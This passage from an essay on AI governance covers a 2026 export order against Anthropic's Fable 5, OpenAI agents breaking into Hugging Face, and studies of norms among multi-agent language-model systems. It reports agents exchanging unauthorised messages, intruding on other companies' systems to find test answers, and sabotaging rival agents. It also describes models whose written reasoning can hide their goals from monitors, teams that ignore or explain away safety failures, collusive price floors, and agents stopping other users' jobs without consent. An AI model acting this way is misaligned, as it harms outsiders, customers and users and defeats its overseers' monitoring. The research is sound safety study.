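Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic tested other models, including weaker ones from competitors, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order removed almost no risk, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but the government's letter contained no evidence against it.

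Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless programming requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and to warn it promptly about serious ways around its safeguards. The Commerce Department then dropped the licence requirement (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The controls ended on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

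The suspension took away about 5% of a year's use of Fable 5, which happens to equal c in the calculation. AI users as a whole lost much less because they could switch to other models. A mistaken order of this kind can end within weeks, unlike the Locomotive Act, but officials had no agreed standard for when to issue one. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating such bypasses, based partly on how much they add to what attackers can already do. An improvised formal order thus led companies to write soft law, which Anthropic hopes governments will eventually codify. Faegre Drinker notes that Demis Hassabis also cited the restrictions as a reason for predictable procedures and expert review.

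The order controlled access to models that Anthropic had already released. The break-in at Hugging Face a month later was mainly the work of a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a similar order would probably not have prevented it.

### Whether the companies learned

Supporters of letting norms lead can reasonably describe the summer as an example of trial and error. The accident was survivable. OpenAI published a long account of it and let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour. Anthropic checked its own records within days. When another OpenAI model escaped in September, the company paused without waiting for reports of harm to outsiders. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

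Advocates of early rules can answer that OpenAI changed course only after its agents had broken into other companies. The warning in May wasn't enough to make it do so, even though the company already had suitable monitors. Axios adds that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will allow enough time for safety in future, and that several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI.

The evidence is mixed. OpenAI learned quickly after a visible accident with an identifiable victim, but much less from an internal warning that had hurt nobody. That is a serious weakness if the first harm to outsiders could be irreversible. Luck also seems to have limited the damage, since the agents were looking for test answers and OpenAI didn't know for days that they were inside another company's systems.

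OpenAI also faced possible lawsuits, the prospect of new legislation and its duty under SB 53 to follow its own framework, so this was not a test of norms alone. With no federal statute in force and only a voluntary accord, companies made most of the changes themselves. But OpenAI did not conclude that voluntary measures were enough. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to set safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn, which combines an early start with the revisions that the middle position favours.

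### Which harms give warnings

A harm gives useful warning if smaller versions of it happen first and people notice them in time to respond. Some of the harms people fear from AI fit that description much better than others.

| Harm | Would smaller versions come first? | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, defamation and fake images | Yes, often and in public | Partly, through corrections and compensation |
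| Agents breaking into computer systems | Yes, as in 2026 | Often, though nobody can make stolen data secret again |
| Release of a dangerous model that anyone can download | Perhaps, if earlier models did milder damage | No, because copies remain |
| An engineered pandemic | Perhaps not | No |
| Loss of control over a model that hides its behaviour | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |

Even computer break-ins could cause serious harm before people can respond. The July agents did limited damage, but a later group might disable a hospital network or a power grid before anyone had time to learn from a milder attack.

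The first successful attempt to engineer a pandemic could itself be the disaster. Failed attempts might give some warning, but the people behind them would try to keep them secret. AI developers can test whether a model would help someone make a weapon, which provides evidence without anyone being hurt. These tests help only if developers run them honestly and act even when the results are ambiguous.

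A deceptive model could defeat the warning system. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Forlini points to research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's actual goals. OpenAI says it designed its training to reduce that risk. But if a model learned to hide its intentions, its record would look clean, and people might trust it with more access as a result.

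For such harms, developers have to find dangers before an accident reveals them. Barkett and colleagues recommend a "pre-mortem", in which a company imagines before a release that the release has ended in disaster and works out which decisions could have caused it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to document why a major training run is safe before they continue it. OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve. Those industries also had decades of accidents to learn from.

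## Norms that form among AI agents

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, and companies increasingly run them in groups. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been exchanging unauthorised messages. People can't follow such exchanges as they happen, so it would help if agents developed norms that kept their behaviour orderly. Otherwise somebody has to give them rules.

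### Prescribed and emergent norms

Computer scientists studied this choice long before language models existed. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2020) describes two traditions. In the prescriptive one, a norm is an explicit permission, obligation or prohibition. A designer writes it before the system starts, or a central program writes it while the system is running. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017) credits Shoham and Tennenholtz with pioneering the method of writing norms before the system starts.

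In the emergence tradition, which the same paper traces to Robert Axelrod, agents learn from one another which of several actions to prefer. Researchers say a norm has emerged once a chosen percentage of agents follow it. This test is looser than the one for human social norms because no agent has to disapprove when another breaks the norm, and many "emergent norms" among agents are only conventions.

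Rules that a designer fixes in advance can stop fitting when conditions change. Emergent norms adapt, but they aren't written down, so different agents may follow different norms or interpret the same one differently. Morris-Martin and colleagues propose a compromise that borrows from Ostrom's design principles. Ordinary agents request a new norm when they run into a problem, specialised agents draft and vote on it, and a final authority called the "Oracle" approves it.

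Software designers can sometimes build a system in which agents are unable to break a rule, so there is no need to punish them. Legislatures rarely have this option.

### Conventions among language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a version of the naming game. In each round, two agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five rounds but wasn't told that it belonged to a group. Groups of 24 settled on one letter by about round 15 with three of the four models, and took longer with the oldest. Groups of 200 also settled on one letter.

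The groups also had preferences that their members lacked. When the only choices were Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked M 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Yet all 40 groups of these agents ended up using M.

The bias came from how agents reacted to their history. When an agent had tried each letter once and failed both times, it returned to M 85% of the time if it had tried M first, but returned to Q only 45% of the time if it had tried Q first. By an agent's third round, this gave M about 56% of the choices, and every success then added to M's lead. A developer who tested agents one at a time would have missed this. The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose groups chose M 26 times out of 40. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

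Flint Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other. The table shows how many of these agents it took to convert the rest.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
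| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In the comparable experiment with people, the threshold for overturning a convention was about 25%. Among agents, it depended on the model and on which letter the group had adopted, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any agents pushing for a change. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three rounds, which may have made them easier to convert. Still, a convention that one agent in 48 can overturn offers little protection against someone who wants to introduce a harmful one.

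Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have been repeating material from their training data. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models, most of which identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. In a *Reply* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that all the models they questioned answered as if they had a single partner. Agents that stuck with their first success would have kept the group from agreeing, and a minority could never have converted them.

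The reply is persuasive about the minorities. The objection also matters less for governing agents than for social science, since agents that converge because of their training still converge. A more serious limit is that no agent could gain by using a different letter from its partner, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents follow a norm when breaking it would benefit them.

*Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024) comes closer to showing a social norm backed by disapproval. In its simulation, an agent named Carlos adopted a rule against smoking indoors and later reminded another agent of the rule when that agent broke it. But the researchers had included "norm entrepreneurs" to promote such rules, and any language model's training data contains a great deal about smoking bans.

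### Teams with a shared goal

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents behaved less ethically than single agents, even though developers had trained each agent to behave well. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used five of Anthropic's models to investigate why.

One of their tasks was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions set goals of catching at least 95% of cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated no one without sepsis, that would cost 27 × $4,000 +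 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within budget.

A single agent did a sepsis detection task alone, or a project manager divided it among eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the team's detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's record in one team is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another.

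Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover the problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or pass it on. After the researchers controlled for differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the average gap fell from 24 points to 4. This is a statistical association, and on the news task the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

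The agents were arguably following a norm, since users generally want an agent to do its assigned task and leave other people's files alone. But when all eight programmer agents followed it, nobody checked the whole program.

Several remedies that resemble informal norms did not work reliably. A group chat helped two models somewhat on the sepsis task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

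Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. A safety specification that the project manager wrote and shared added 15 points, apparently by making the agents more cautious. Together they added 32 points, more than the 24-point advantage of a single agent. Only the combination was reliable across models. Both remedies are prescribed arrangements, like a job description and a policy in a human organisation.

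Rules for individual agents can also fail to cover what a group does. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an espionage campaign in which attackers divided harmful work among several agents, and Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the pieces.

### Agents that serve different people

The members of those teams at least had the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of agents that each serve a different person but share one resource, and compared these teams with a coordinator, one agent that serves everyone. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, with the team's agents able to message one another.

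| What the users share | Measure of success | Coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for merging code before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |
| A group order or booking | One user's special request honoured | About twice as often as the team | |

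Larger groups did worse at sharing the computing budget, partly because many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the percentage of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, but Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

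Talking helped the agents much less reliably than it had the players in Ostrom's laboratory. It raised Opus 5's score on the computing budget from 7% to 30%. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 agents did better when they could only leave notes in shared records than when they could also send messages. In the group orders, another agent nearly always told the agent placing the order about the special request, but that agent often placed the order before the message arrived.

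The remedies differed from one setting to the next:

- On the computing budget, a lead agent told to rank jobs by value brought teams of four and eight above the coordinator, but not teams of sixteen.
- In the clinic, firmer booking instructions for every agent raised Opus 5's success from 71% to 95%.
- In the group orders, it made almost no difference to let only a lead agent check out. When the platform instead refused to complete an order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded on a second attempt, compared with 46% without the change.

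Someone who controlled all the agents, or the platform they used, had to introduce each of these. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces may have no such person.

### Truces and price floors

Agents have occasionally created order without such help. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing about the others. They soon began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts and disguising hostile code. Most of these conflicts ended by force or never ended with the older models, but 98% ended in a truce with Mythos 5.

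Some Mythos 5 agents organised a contest to decide which language the program should use, and the losers accepted the result. This is impressive as self-government, but the losing agents gave up what their users had asked for without giving those users a say.

Agents can also agree at the expense of outsiders. In another of the company's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods, each instructed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Nobody designed that norm, and the sellers followed it closely, but it would have made customers pay more.

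### Copies, reputations and redesign

The clearest lesson for human institutions is that a specific person needs the authority and the duty to check the work as a whole. Psychologists had described diffusion of responsibility in people by 1968, so the agents mainly add a convenient way to test remedies. Researchers can run the same team of agents thirty times and change one instruction, which they couldn't do with the staff of NASA. The results still can't show how people would respond, and three differences make it risky to apply findings about agents to people, or the reverse.

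Agents may be copies of one model, and copies can settle on a convention quickly. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their working version of some code the same name. But copies also make the same mistake at the same moment. Agents sharing a job queue sent it 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that giving each of nine agents a different private number reduced this problem. Groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 7.25 of eight jobs with different numbers, 6.00 without numbers, and 5.12 when all nine agents had the same number. People seldom need this kind of help because they already differ from one another.

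Hayek's argument from scattered knowledge is also weaker for copies of a model, since they know much the same things. Even when agents hold different facts, they may not use them well. Anthropic split information among groups of four agents so that it pointed to the right choice only when combined. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

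Reputation may not attach to agents either, because it requires a lasting identity and somebody who remembers. An owner can copy an agent or give it a new job at any time. In the repeated game, an agent that disappears after one task has a δ close to zero, so the threat of later punishment won't deter it. Its owner usually remains, and others could hold the owner responsible if they could trace the agent. That wouldn't deter an owner who, like spammers, doesn't mind a bad reputation. People may also treat agents less fairly than they treat each other. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return.

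Agents could give reputations to people. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical welfare system in which one agency's agent labels an applicant "high risk". Other agencies' agents receive the label without the evidence behind it. Because these agents use similar data and methods, they tend to agree, and their agreement looks like independent confirmation. The result is a system for scoring citizens that no official chose. The scenario draws on SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system whose risk labels could pass from one agency to another.

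Finally, people can redesign agents. A new instruction changed the behavior of every agent in the clinic at once, whereas a profession might need years to change a habit. *Social Priors* (2026) describes five agents fishing a simulated lake, where replacing just one agent with a more or less cooperative one changed how the group used the fish.

But each owner can redesign only their own agents, and may prefer agents that take more than their share. A platform can impose a rule on every agent that uses it, as in the group orders, but the open web has no operator that could do this.
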